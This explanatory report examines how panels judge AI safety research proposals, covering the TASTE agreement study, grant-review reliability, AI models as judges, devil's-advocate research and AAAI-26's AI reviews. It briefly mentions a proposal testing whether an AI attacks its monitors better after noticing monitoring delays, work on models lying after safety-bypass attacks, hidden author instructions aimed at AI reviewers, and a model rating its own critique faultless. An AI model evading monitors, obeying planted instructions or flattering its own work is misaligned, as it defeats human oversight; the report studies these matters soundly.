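An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues started from 93 projects that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. The model worked out questions that might have prompted these projects. The team added some questions of their own and kept 45. For each question the model wrote 80 proposals, and AI graders, with some human guidance, cut them to three. Each of the 135 proposals has fewer than 300 words and sets out a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach. One would test whether an AI system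 attacks its monitors more successfully if it has noticed side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

The raters had six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them rated each proposal from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher), and stated for each question whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed disagreements within each pair, and individually revised their scores. Because the two pairs did not confer, Baig and colleagues could test a researcher's preferences against those of the other pair, whom they call held-out researchers.

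All the proposals were for experiments that nobody had run yet, so the raters had no results to judge. Like prize judges, they were assessing an argument that a project is worth doing, rather than whether a conclusion follows. Two people can agree that the cable objection defeats *Paid to Stop* and still disagree about whether the idea deserves money, and TASTE is mainly evidence about questions like whether an idea deserves money. Cooper and colleagues' raters had the narrower task of scoring a critique against a fixed text, and they gave fairly similar scores.

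### Agreement before and after discussion

The table shows how often held-out researchers shared a rater's preference between two proposals for the same question. The number of preferences is in brackets.

| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

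Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but part of that rise comes from keeping only the strongly confident judgments, which raises agreement to 59%. Discussion accounts for the rest. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion, a drop small enough to be chance.

The increase from 59% to 68% could also be chance. Excluding ties, the 68% is based on 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that researcher's agreement with others was only two points higher than across all of the same researcher's judgments before discussion. The best evidence that discussion helped is that agreement was 57% when Baig and colleagues simply averaged the two partners' original scores. The conversations may therefore have done more than cancel out random errors, but the 57% is based on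 just 44 comparisons.

Strongly confident judgments made up less than a fifth of the total after discussion. Even if the 68% figure is accurate, a panel that trusted only those judgments would have no reliable verdict on most pairs of entries.

The researchers agreed more about large differences. When a strongly confident rater scored two proposals at least two points apart after discussion, held-out researchers agreed 83% of the time, though there were only 18 such comparisons. For proposals written for different questions, they agreed 79% of the time across 135 pairs. Most proposals were closer than that, and nearly three-quarters of all scores were 2 or 3. The AI graders had already removed the weakest proposals, so the raters had to make fine distinctions. A panel reading unfiltered entries would probably agree more in its first round, but might do no better than TASTE's researchers when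 choosing between finalists.

Discussion can also lead partners to agree more with each other without agreeing more with anyone else, so two panels might each reach a consensus and choose different proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, describes earlier work in which panel discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers but did not make the final score more reliable.

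### Grant reviewers have the same problem

Agreement among reviewers is also low outside AI safety. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian research funders, which collected 134,991 reviews between 2013 and 2024. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was between 0.18 and 0.29.

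To compare this with TASTE, suppose that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Two reviewers with reliability *r* then put two randomly chosen applications in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

which is 56% for *r* = 0.18 and 59% for *r* = 0.29. The safety researchers' 53% has a margin of error of about five points, so they may be no worse than grant reviewers.

Averaging more reviewers helps, but slowly. The average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

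*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good," requires 8 reviewers if *r* is 0.29 and 14 if *r* is 0.18. The Worldviews Contest's rules allowed at most 8 judges in the final round and 4 in the round before it.

Choosing different judges might not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than average. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few unusual reviewers would change little. Training also has a mixed record. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* describes a randomised trial in which personal reports on reviewers' scoring did not raise agreement more than general feedback did.

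*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists several studies with single-reviewer reliabilities of about 0.2, but also two with much higher agreement. In one of these, the Marie Curie study, reviewers agreed closely even before they met. The study's explanation is that the applications may have been unusually good, which would not help a panel whose entries vary widely in quality.

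### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had Claude Fable 5, a newer AI model, summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause.

The largest share of disagreements, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. In 6%, both had found the text confusing, and 5% were about how well a proposal answered its question. The remaining 19% had other causes.

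In one conversation, a researcher preferred a simple first test of whether attempts to bypass a model's safety training leave detectable traces. Her partner thought this too obvious and preferred another proposal, citing evidence that models sometimes lie after such attacks. She had not seen the relevant papers. After they exchanged reasons, she gave the two proposals equal scores, but each still ranked their original favourite first.

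About a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text or unfamiliarity with earlier work. An AI critique could help with these by quoting the overlooked sentence or naming the earlier paper. The 44% that came from different expectations or priorities are harder to resolve, because they can occur without either researcher making a mistake. In *Paid to Stop*, for example, a judge who thinks engineers can build a sensor that the system cannot fake will value the repaired proposal more than a colleague who doubts they can, even if both read it carefully.

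These percentages depend on one AI model's reading of the transcripts. They also leave out mistakes that both partners made, since those caused no disagreement. Misreading could therefore reduce accuracy more than its 17% share suggests.

### Ten minutes per proposal

The schedule allowed each researcher 90 minutes to rate the 15 proposals for five questions, and 60 minutes to discuss them. This comes to

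(90 + 60) / 15 = 10 minutes

per researcher per proposal, six for reading and scoring alone and four for discussion. With four researchers on each proposal, the whole set of 135 took about 90 researcher-hours.

A reader of the post announcing *TASTE* made the same calculation and doubted that ten minutes is enough to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues had some evidence for this from a separate comparison, which used proposals of about 500 words and had no discussion or confidence ratings. Agreement was around 50%, and they concluded that the reviewers would have needed both more time and a discussion. AI Alignment Awards also had 500-word entries.

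More time may not be enough either. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals in the first selection round for the Anthropic fellowship without telling the selectors that an AI had written them. Nobody noticed, and although one proposal came last, the other came 37th out of 74. From this and other feedback, they believe that researchers with up to 30 minutes can find the best AI proposals comparable to human ones. They attribute this partly to the quality of the proposals and partly to the limits of a quick review, but a trial with two entries can't show how much each contributed.

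### AI models as judges and as advisers

To test AI models on clear-cut judgments, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that held-out researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. Of 19 models released up to July 2026, Fable 5 did best with 60%, and the lowest score was 41%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so most were indistinguishable from guessing.

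The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is less certain than it looks. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without them, 52 pairs remain, and the estimates are 62% for Fable 5 and about 70% for the researchers. Another reader of the announcement objected that the researchers had talked to each other, whereas the models had worked alone. One of the study's authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

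Baig and colleagues found two biases in the models, one of which was sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the two proposals changed the probability that the least consistent model gave to each by 25 percentage points on average, compared with only 4 for Fable 5. A panel can reduce this bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the answers, as the researchers did.

The other bias, which matters more for a prize, is that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed to judge the idea itself. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of pairs from different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, it agreed on 31% of pairs if it could see the question and 47% if it could not. There were only 18 such pairs, but hiding the question also raised the average for five leading models by 17 points.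 Contest entries usually answer the same question, so a panel would be using the model on the kind of pair where it did worst. Hiding the question would partly help, unless relevance is one of the prize's criteria.

Showing models examples of the researchers' past ratings does not reliably help. With examples, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

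A judgment that differs from researchers' may still be right, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. AI models look stronger where results can be measured. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts design experiments for eight machine-learning tasks, while another AI wrote the code. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on each task to reach the scores that both achieved. But it could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, and a prize judge gets no such feedback.

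The evidence is weaker when models have to choose before seeing any results. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models each propose sets of five small experiments based on a recent paper and rank them. Other AI systems then ran every experiment and judged its value. The models' top-ranked experiments were better than random picks, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the experiments the models had written first.

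A model's judgment of novelty may be useful even when the model picks the wrong winner. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their judgments of importance, which correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with those choices (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no influence on which proposal they preferred. A panel could therefore ask a model whether an idea is new and what earlier work it resembles, and leave the choice of winner to people. Nobody has tested whether such advice would make TASTE's researchers agree more.

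### Why a change in the standard is hard to see

If a panel starts using AI advice, its organisers will want to know whether the panel's judgments have improved or worsened. Comparing them with other experts' judgments is a poor test when experts rarely agree.

Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that two researchers each identify it with probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree with probability

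*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Two judges who independently pick the better proposal with probability *p* would agree 53% of the time if *p* were about 62%. If advice raised one judge's accuracy by ten points, to 72%, her agreement with an unaided colleague would rise only to about 55%. A trial would need roughly 6,500 comparisons in each group, aided and unaided, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. A ten-point drop in accuracy would be just as hard to detect. The calculation also assumes that one proposal is really better, which is doubtful when so many disagreements are about priorities.

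Using only pairs on which the experts are strongly confident makes the test more sensitive. If two researchers agree 68% of the time, the same formula gives each an accuracy of 80%, and raising one researcher's accuracy by ten points would raise agreement to 74%. Detecting that increase would take about 900 comparisons in each group. But less than a fifth of the judgments in TASTE were strongly confident after discussion, so the organisers would have to collect nearly 5,000 per group to get 900. The test would also miss any effect of the advice on close decisions, where a panel most needs help.

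## Assigned devil's advocates in human groups

Researchers were appointing people to argue against their own group decades before AI could write a critique. The groups often worked on questions with no known correct answer, such as which strategy a company should adopt. Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies of the two main methods since 1969 in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*.

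### Attacking a plan or proposing a rival

In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, someone argues for a rival plan based on different assumptions, and the group weighs the two. According to the management researcher Cosier, the fundamental difference between the methods is that dialectical inquiry requires a specific alternative.

A devil's advocate on *Paid to Stop* would raise the cable objection. The entry assumes that the system runs until somebody stops it. Someone using dialectical inquiry might start from the opposite assumption and propose that the warehouse stop every hour unless an operator presses a button to let it continue. Under that plan, removing the cable would stop the warehouse.

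Researchers usually compare these methods with a group that simply discusses the problem until it agrees, or with what *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* calls the traditional expert approach, in which decisions rest on staff experts' analyses and proposals. Both of these comparison approaches have rough equivalents on a prize panel.

| Method | What the group works from | Equivalent on a prize panel |
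|---|---|---|
| Expert approach | One expert's proposal | Judges read only the entry |
| Consensus | Its own discussion | Judges talk until they agree |
| Devil's advocacy | A plan and an attack on it | Judges read the entry and a critique |
| Dialectical inquiry | Two rival plans | Judges follow a debate between two proposals |

The last equivalence is the loosest, because in a debate about whether one entry is sound, the opponent only has to show that the entry fails, and proposing a better rival doesn't show that. The hourly button may be a better idea than the payments, but a judge could prefer it without noticing the cable problem. Dialectical inquiry suits a panel choosing between finalists, which already has rival plans to compare.

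Designers of AI tools don't always distinguish devil's advocacy from dialectical inquiry. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), where groups choose the best applicant, an AI "devil's advocate" is instructed to pick a rival to the group's favourite and give strong reasons for choosing that rival, which is much closer to dialectical inquiry.

### Better recommendations from less satisfied groups

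Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (1986). Groups in a laboratory analysed a business case and recommended a strategy. In the groups using the first two methods, some members drew up recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The other members attacked these under devil's advocacy, or developed a rival set under dialectical inquiry. The researchers compared the rated quality of the groups' recommendations and assumptions.

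Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, attributed the advantage to better use of members' individual abilities. Groups using either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations than their average member, while consensus groups did not. This suggests that discussion alone may not be enough for a panel, which fits the results of TASTE, where discussion in pairs did not raise agreement across all judgments.

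However, these groups could rewrite their plans after hearing the objections, which a prize panel can't do with an entry. Their scores reflect the improved plans, so some of the benefit may have come from repairs, like the two-point payment in *Paid to Stop*, rather than from better judgment of the original plans. The quality scores were also human judgments, with the same problems as other ratings of proposals.

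Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, is more directly relevant to verdicts. It uses the expert approach as its baseline. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as finding that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. A judge who reads an entry with a critique is in much the same position as someone who heard a devil's advocate.

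Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, the opposite of the 1986 result, but took longer over their plans. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also found that devil's advocacy worked better, in groups meeting in person or by computer. According to Fjermestad, experiments generally favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry.

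The field studies used practising managers, who are more like prize judges than the students used in most of the experiments. But a case study can rarely show what the managers would have decided without the method. The experiments are better evidence of the difference the method makes, and their results give a panel little reason to pay for a rival proposal when a critique is cheaper. Elasky and colleagues also found that AI judges did about as well with one critique as with a full debate.

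Intelligence analysts face a similar problem because they often have to judge a question long before anyone knows the answer. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) reviewed research on 12 formal techniques for analysts and found moderate to strong evidence for three, including devil's advocacy. Yet when he surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, a third said they never used such techniques. Analysts used them more if they had relevant training or thought the techniques valuable, while time pressure made no significant difference. Judges of proposals may likewise leave critiques unread because they expect little from them, even when they have time to read them.

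### Dissent from someone who means it

The main objection to devil's advocacy is that people respond differently to an opponent who is playing a role. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested this. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other group members but were all written by the experimenters. Two members shared the participant's preference for a low award. A third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high one. When B dissented, participants learned either that this was B's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases, so any difference in the thoughts participants listed afterwards had to come from how they saw B.

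In an early comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to think of more support for what they already believed. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then measured how many solutions people came up with and how good these were. A sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who the group knew actually held the assigned position. The assignment itself therefore seems to have weakened the advocate's effect, even when the advocate held the view.

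Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with the writer of a book on dissent, suggests that this is because nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. A sincere opponent might change her mind if the group answers her well, but a devil's advocate will carry on regardless, so the group has less reason to work out a good answer.

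Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three to compare how well real and assigned disagreement counter people's tendency to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Groups whose members began with different preferences resisted this tendency better than groups that had only a devil's advocate. A panel can get some of the same benefit at no cost by assigning each entry to judges who are likely to disagree about it. However, De Dreu and Weingart conclude that the advantage of early disagreement quickly breaks down as conflict becomes more intense.

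These experiments measured how widely people thought or searched, which is only part of what a panel needs. The judge can check the cable objection without thinking of anything new, whether or not the critic believes it. Sincerity should matter more for an objection she can't check, such as the one about the faked sensor, which is useful only if she takes it seriously enough to think it through.

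### AI in the role

According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people appointed as critics also struggle to argue for points they don't believe, and colleagues may come to dislike or isolate someone who constantly objects. Using an AI critic avoids the second problem. But the judges know that the organisers told it to object, so they might discount its objections, as groups do when a person is playing a role.

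Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, ran an early test with GPT-3.5, a now very old model. They recruited 350 people online, who formed 120 groups, usually of three. Each group predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw a prediction from a separate AI system, RiskComp, discussed the case and voted.

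Some groups had no critic, and the others had one of four kinds, all using GPT-3.5. The critic attacked either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short objections at the start or took part in the discussion, replying when a member defended the view it was attacking.

Only the critic that took part in the discussion and attacked RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than those without a critic. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points if it was similar across cases. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). Even if none of the four critics had any effect, up to 19% of experiments would show an effect for at least one of them, in either direction, that was significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁴).

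None of the critics significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, which is the nearest equivalent to accepting a flawed entry. One critic did ask a very good question: "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" It was, because the researchers had left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences out of its training data. Its accuracy on those defendants was 48%, compared with 66% overall. But the group could hardly check for this bias, because its practice cases had included no such defendants.

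Attacking the majority's opinion had no significant effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have lacked persuasive arguments, as people assigned the role often do, or that the attacks may have made members less confident and less willing to talk. A critique of a prize entry is more like an attack on RiskComp, since it criticises an outsider's work instead of the judges' own view. But when the judges are about to reject an entry, a traditional devil's advocate would argue for it, in effect by supplying a steelman, so a panel that orders only critiques has no advocate against false rejection.

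The most accurate groups had the lowest opinion of their own performance. They also rated their teammates' information less useful than groups without a critic did (3.8 compared with 4.4 out of 5). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort even as it improved the decisions. This resembles the 1986 result, in which the groups that felt best about their work did worse. Whether judges liked an aid is therefore a poor guide for contest organisers deciding whether it works.

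### Whether people discount an AI's objections

More recent experiments have studied groups in which some members have more power than others. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" to make company decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader. In one condition, an AI posted a counterargument to the majority after every eight messages. In another, the junior could also privately send the AI an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own.

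The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more open and the juniors more satisfied. Having the AI relay the juniors' objections led them to take part more, but they were less satisfied and felt less safe speaking up. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the seniors discounted messages they thought came from the AI. The juniors then felt ignored even though the group had received their views.

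This is the most direct sign that people discount AI critics. A person's sincere objections carried less weight because they seemed to come from a machine. But the AI was both a machine and an opponent whose job was to disagree, and the experiment doesn't show how much the seniors were reacting to each. Lee and colleagues also set out to study the members' experience, not whether the groups made better decisions.

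An objection that people discount may still help someone else speak up. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also put an AI devil's advocate into groups with juniors. One junior said of the effect, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but another thought the AI wasn't worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. On a prize panel, a judge with private doubts about a popular entry might voice them more readily after a critique has raised a similar point. Collecting scores before the discussion would also bring out those doubts without any AI.

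A panel can remove one reason for discounting by leaving its critic free to find nothing wrong, as Elasky and colleagues did. Suppose that the critic objects to 90% of flawed entries and 30% of sound ones, and that half of the finalists are flawed. The probability that a finalist is flawed, given that the critic objects to it, is then

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 75%.

The judge would have some reason to take the objection seriously before checking it. Researchers could easily test whether judges would respond this way by borrowing the design with person B. Two groups of judges would read the same critique of an entry, one believing that the AI had been told to object and the other that it could have approved the entry.

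## AI reviews beside human reviews at the AAAI-26 conference

In most of the experiments described so far, the judges' decisions had no consequences. In the second half of 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave AI critiques to reviewers whose verdicts helped decide which papers its 2026 conference accepted. The conference received more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to judge them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review got one labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each, and replaced no human reviewers.

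Most AI papers report experiments or proofs, so their reviewers have more to check than the judge of an entry like *Paid to Stop*. But the reviewers also had to decide whether each paper was new and important enough to accept. No test can settle that, and it is the part of their work most like a prize panel's.

### How the system wrote a review

The system used GPT-5, then OpenAI's most capable available model, in five stages, each of which could draw on the results of the earlier ones:

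1. Story: whether the evidence supports the contribution that the paper claims.
2. Presentation: whether a researcher can follow the paper.
3. Evaluations: whether the experiments, comparisons and statistics are adequate.
4. Correctness: whether the equations, proofs and algorithms are right.
5. Significance: how the paper compares with earlier work.

The model could run code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. The final version listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation.

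Running code would not help with the cable objection to *Paid to Stop*, so a prize panel would depend mainly on the first and last stages. The panel would also have to change the search instructions, which told the model to ignore preprints and other work that had not been peer reviewed. Much alignment research appears only as preprints or blog posts, so a critic with these instructions could miss an earlier refutation of an entry.

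A second model screened the reviews for offensive or biased remarks, missing sections and clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. This model did not see the papers, so it couldn't check whether an objection was true. Apart from some manual inspection, only the model that wrote each review checked its facts. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 reviews and found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

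AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) mentions safeguards against instructions that authors might hide in a paper to influence the AI. A prize would need these too, since its entrants compete for money. Authors whose papers passed the first phase could reply to the AI review, as they could to a human one.

The system found 64% of the errors that another AI model had planted in published papers, compared with 43% for a review written from a single prompt. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance. The significance stage caught 53% of these, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so the system dropped some valid objections when it combined its notes.

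### Who saw the review, and when

AAAI divided reviewing into two phases. In the first, each paper received two human reviews and one AI review. Senior committee members read all three before recommending which papers should advance to the second phase, where more people reviewed them. These senior members and the area chairs above them could see the AI review as soon as it was generated.

Ordinary reviewers saw the AI review much later. If a paper failed in the first phase, they saw it when AAAI released the decision. Otherwise, they saw it after submitting their own reviews, when the authors were about to reply. They could then revise their scores.

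The AI review therefore could not anchor the reviewers' first scores, but it could anchor the senior members' recommendations. A prize panel could likewise have each judge score an entry before opening the critique. The organisers could then compare the judge's scores from before and after reading the critique. The judge would still have to read the whole entry first, so the critique would add to the reading time.

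### What the survey found

Biswas and colleagues sent authors and committee members a questionnaire about each review and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

Respondents rated AI reviews above human reviews on six of the nine criteria. The largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and to the research design (0.49), and thoroughness (0.48). AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria, as respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

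These averages may overstate the AI reviews' lead. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate any review of their work more harshly than committee members do, this imbalance accounts for some of the overall lead. Authors also favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Because participation was voluntary, people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

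About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found concerns that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

Biswas and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to sort 320 written comments by theme, and the results help to explain what the AI overlooked. The most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other complaints were that it dwelt on minor issues, wrote too much, misread papers and did not understand the field well enough. One author, who generally liked the AI's review, said that it sometimes resembled an exhaustive checklist. A review of *Paid to Stop* written in this way might list the cable seventh among twelve weaknesses, after several complaints about wording, and leave the judge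 to work out that the cable is the only weakness that matters.

### Useful reviews and better decisions

In only 13.8% of responses, committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while in 55.6% they said it had not. The questionnaire included no question about whether the review had changed their decision.

The 13.8% is also weak evidence of how much the AI influenced which papers got in. Reviewers received the questionnaire along with the AI review. By then, papers that failed the first phase had already been rejected without reviewers seeing the AI review, and discussion of the rest had not begun. Senior members and area chairs had the AI review while they were making recommendations, so it was most likely to affect theirs. But they supplied only 129 of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews, so their answers had little effect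 on the result.

Even a much higher figure would not show that decisions had improved, because a reviewer can change her mind for the worse. To measure the effect on decisions, AAAI would have needed a comparison group of similar papers without AI reviews, but every paper in full review had one. *Study Details* (2025), a notice for participants from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the survey's purpose as comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of human and AI reviews, so the survey was not designed to test whether decisions improved.

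A comparison by King and Worthington (2026) has a similar limit. Three former journal editors preferred the AI review to the human one in 87% of the pairs they judged, according to Times Higher Education, but this measures the quality of the reviews, not of the verdicts an editor would reach with them.

AAAI's pilot did not measure reviewing time either. The questionnaire had no question about it, and AAAI did not change its timetable. The AI produced 22,977 reviews in a day, but a panel's throughput depends on how fast people can judge. At AAAI, people wrote as many reviews as they would have without the AI and had one more to read for each paper. Complaints about the length of the AI reviews suggest that reading them took some effort.

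### Four judges and one critique

AAAI's reviewers wrote their own reviews before they saw the AI's. In a small case study, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*) instead had people start from an AI critique, without requiring them to read the paper it critiqued.

They chose a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected in 2025. Its four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8, on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, without a score. Four new people, three researchers and a doctoral student, read this critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

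The average score fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but three of the four original reviewers had leaned toward acceptance, while three of the four new ones leaned toward rejection. An experienced area chair considered the results, including separate AI checks of the original human reviews, and also recommended rejection, as ICLR had.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the four people's scores near the borderline by listing many strengths and many weaknesses. That is plausible, but this case can't establish it. The researchers deliberately picked a paper on which reviewers disagreed, so a second group would probably have disagreed less even without a critique. Two of the four never opened the paper, and people with little information may choose a middling score because it seems safe. Unlike the new reviewers, the original ones had also seen the authors' replies.

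With only four people, chance is another possibility. If four new reviewers each gave a rating drawn at random from the original 3, 6, 6 and 8, they would all give a 6 in

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

of cases, or about 6%. So even complete agreement would sometimes occur without any anchoring. To detect anchoring, researchers would need to assign many judges at random to different critiques of the same entries, or to none, and see whether the scores follow the critiques.

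The case does show that some judges will rate a paper without opening it if they have a critique. This would be a serious problem for a prize, because a judge who hasn't read *Paid to Stop* can't tell that the objection about the number of parcels misreads it. All four people found the task easier than an ordinary review, including the two who looked at the paper, but Wang and colleagues do not report how long any of them took. Three thought the procedure improved their work, while the fourth thought it made the work worse and worried that the critique could be biased.

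Wang and colleagues also had ChatGPT-5.1 assess its own critique. The model found no faults in the critique and inferred a rating of 8 for the paper, although it had found at least one fault in each of the four human reviews. This is only one example, but it is a reason for caution about systems like AAAI's, in which a model checks its own review.

### When every judge reads the same critique

If a shared critique produced the agreement among scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, the four scores contain little more information than one, even though they make the panel look reliable. A shared critique could also raise the low agreement that Baig and colleagues found among AI safety researchers without making anyone's judgment more accurate.

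*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a theoretical paper on journal reviewing, describes the problem with a simple model. Each judge's score is a mixture of her own estimate of the entry's quality and the AI's, with weight *w* on the AI's. Let *A* be the variance of the AI's error (its average squared size), *B* the variance of each judge's own error, and *m* the number of judges. If the judges' own errors are independent, the variance of the panel's average score is

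*w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*B* / *m*.

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, because the judges' own errors partly cancel out but the AI error they have all taken on does not.

Suppose that the AI is exactly as accurate as one judge, so *A* and *B* both equal 1, and that each judge gives the AI's review half the weight.

| Number of judges | Error variance without the AI review | Error variance with it |
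|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The shared review helps a single judge a great deal, makes no difference to a panel of three, and more than doubles the error variance for a panel of eight. In a contest like Open Philanthropy's, the shared review would therefore be safer in the early rounds, where one or two people may read each essay, than in a final with up to eight judges.

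The eight judges trust the AI too much. The best weight for them to give it is 1/9, as if it were a ninth judge, which lowers the variance slightly, to 0.11. But a judge would find it hard to give a critique exactly that weight, especially if it is well written and she has little time.

In the model, a shared review might also save work. In one example, two judges who give a fairly inaccurate AI review one-fifth of the weight do slightly better than three judges who work the same total hours without it, because each of the two has more time. These numbers are assumed, not measured. Another assumption is that the AI's errors don't lean in one direction. If an AI critic consistently undervalues unorthodox ideas, the panel will too.

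A prize critique usually offers an objection instead of an estimate of quality, so it may affect judges mainly by directing their attention. Suppose that each of eight judges, reading *Paid to Stop* alone, has a 20% chance of noticing the problem with the cable. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%,

and that judge can tell the others. Now suppose they all first read a critique about something else, and each one's chance falls to 5%. The panel's chance falls to about 34%, slightly less than the 36% that two judges would have if they read the entry without the critique.

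Organisers could reduce this risk by giving judges critiques from different models, or by leaving one or two judges without any. A shorter critique might also have less influence, though Wang and colleagues point out that it could omit evidence the judges need. Withholding critiques doesn't guarantee independent judgements, because some judges may privately consult a chatbot. *Fighting Fire with Fire* warns that if several judges use similar chatbots, the judges' errors will be related in the same way, but the organisers won't know what advice they received.

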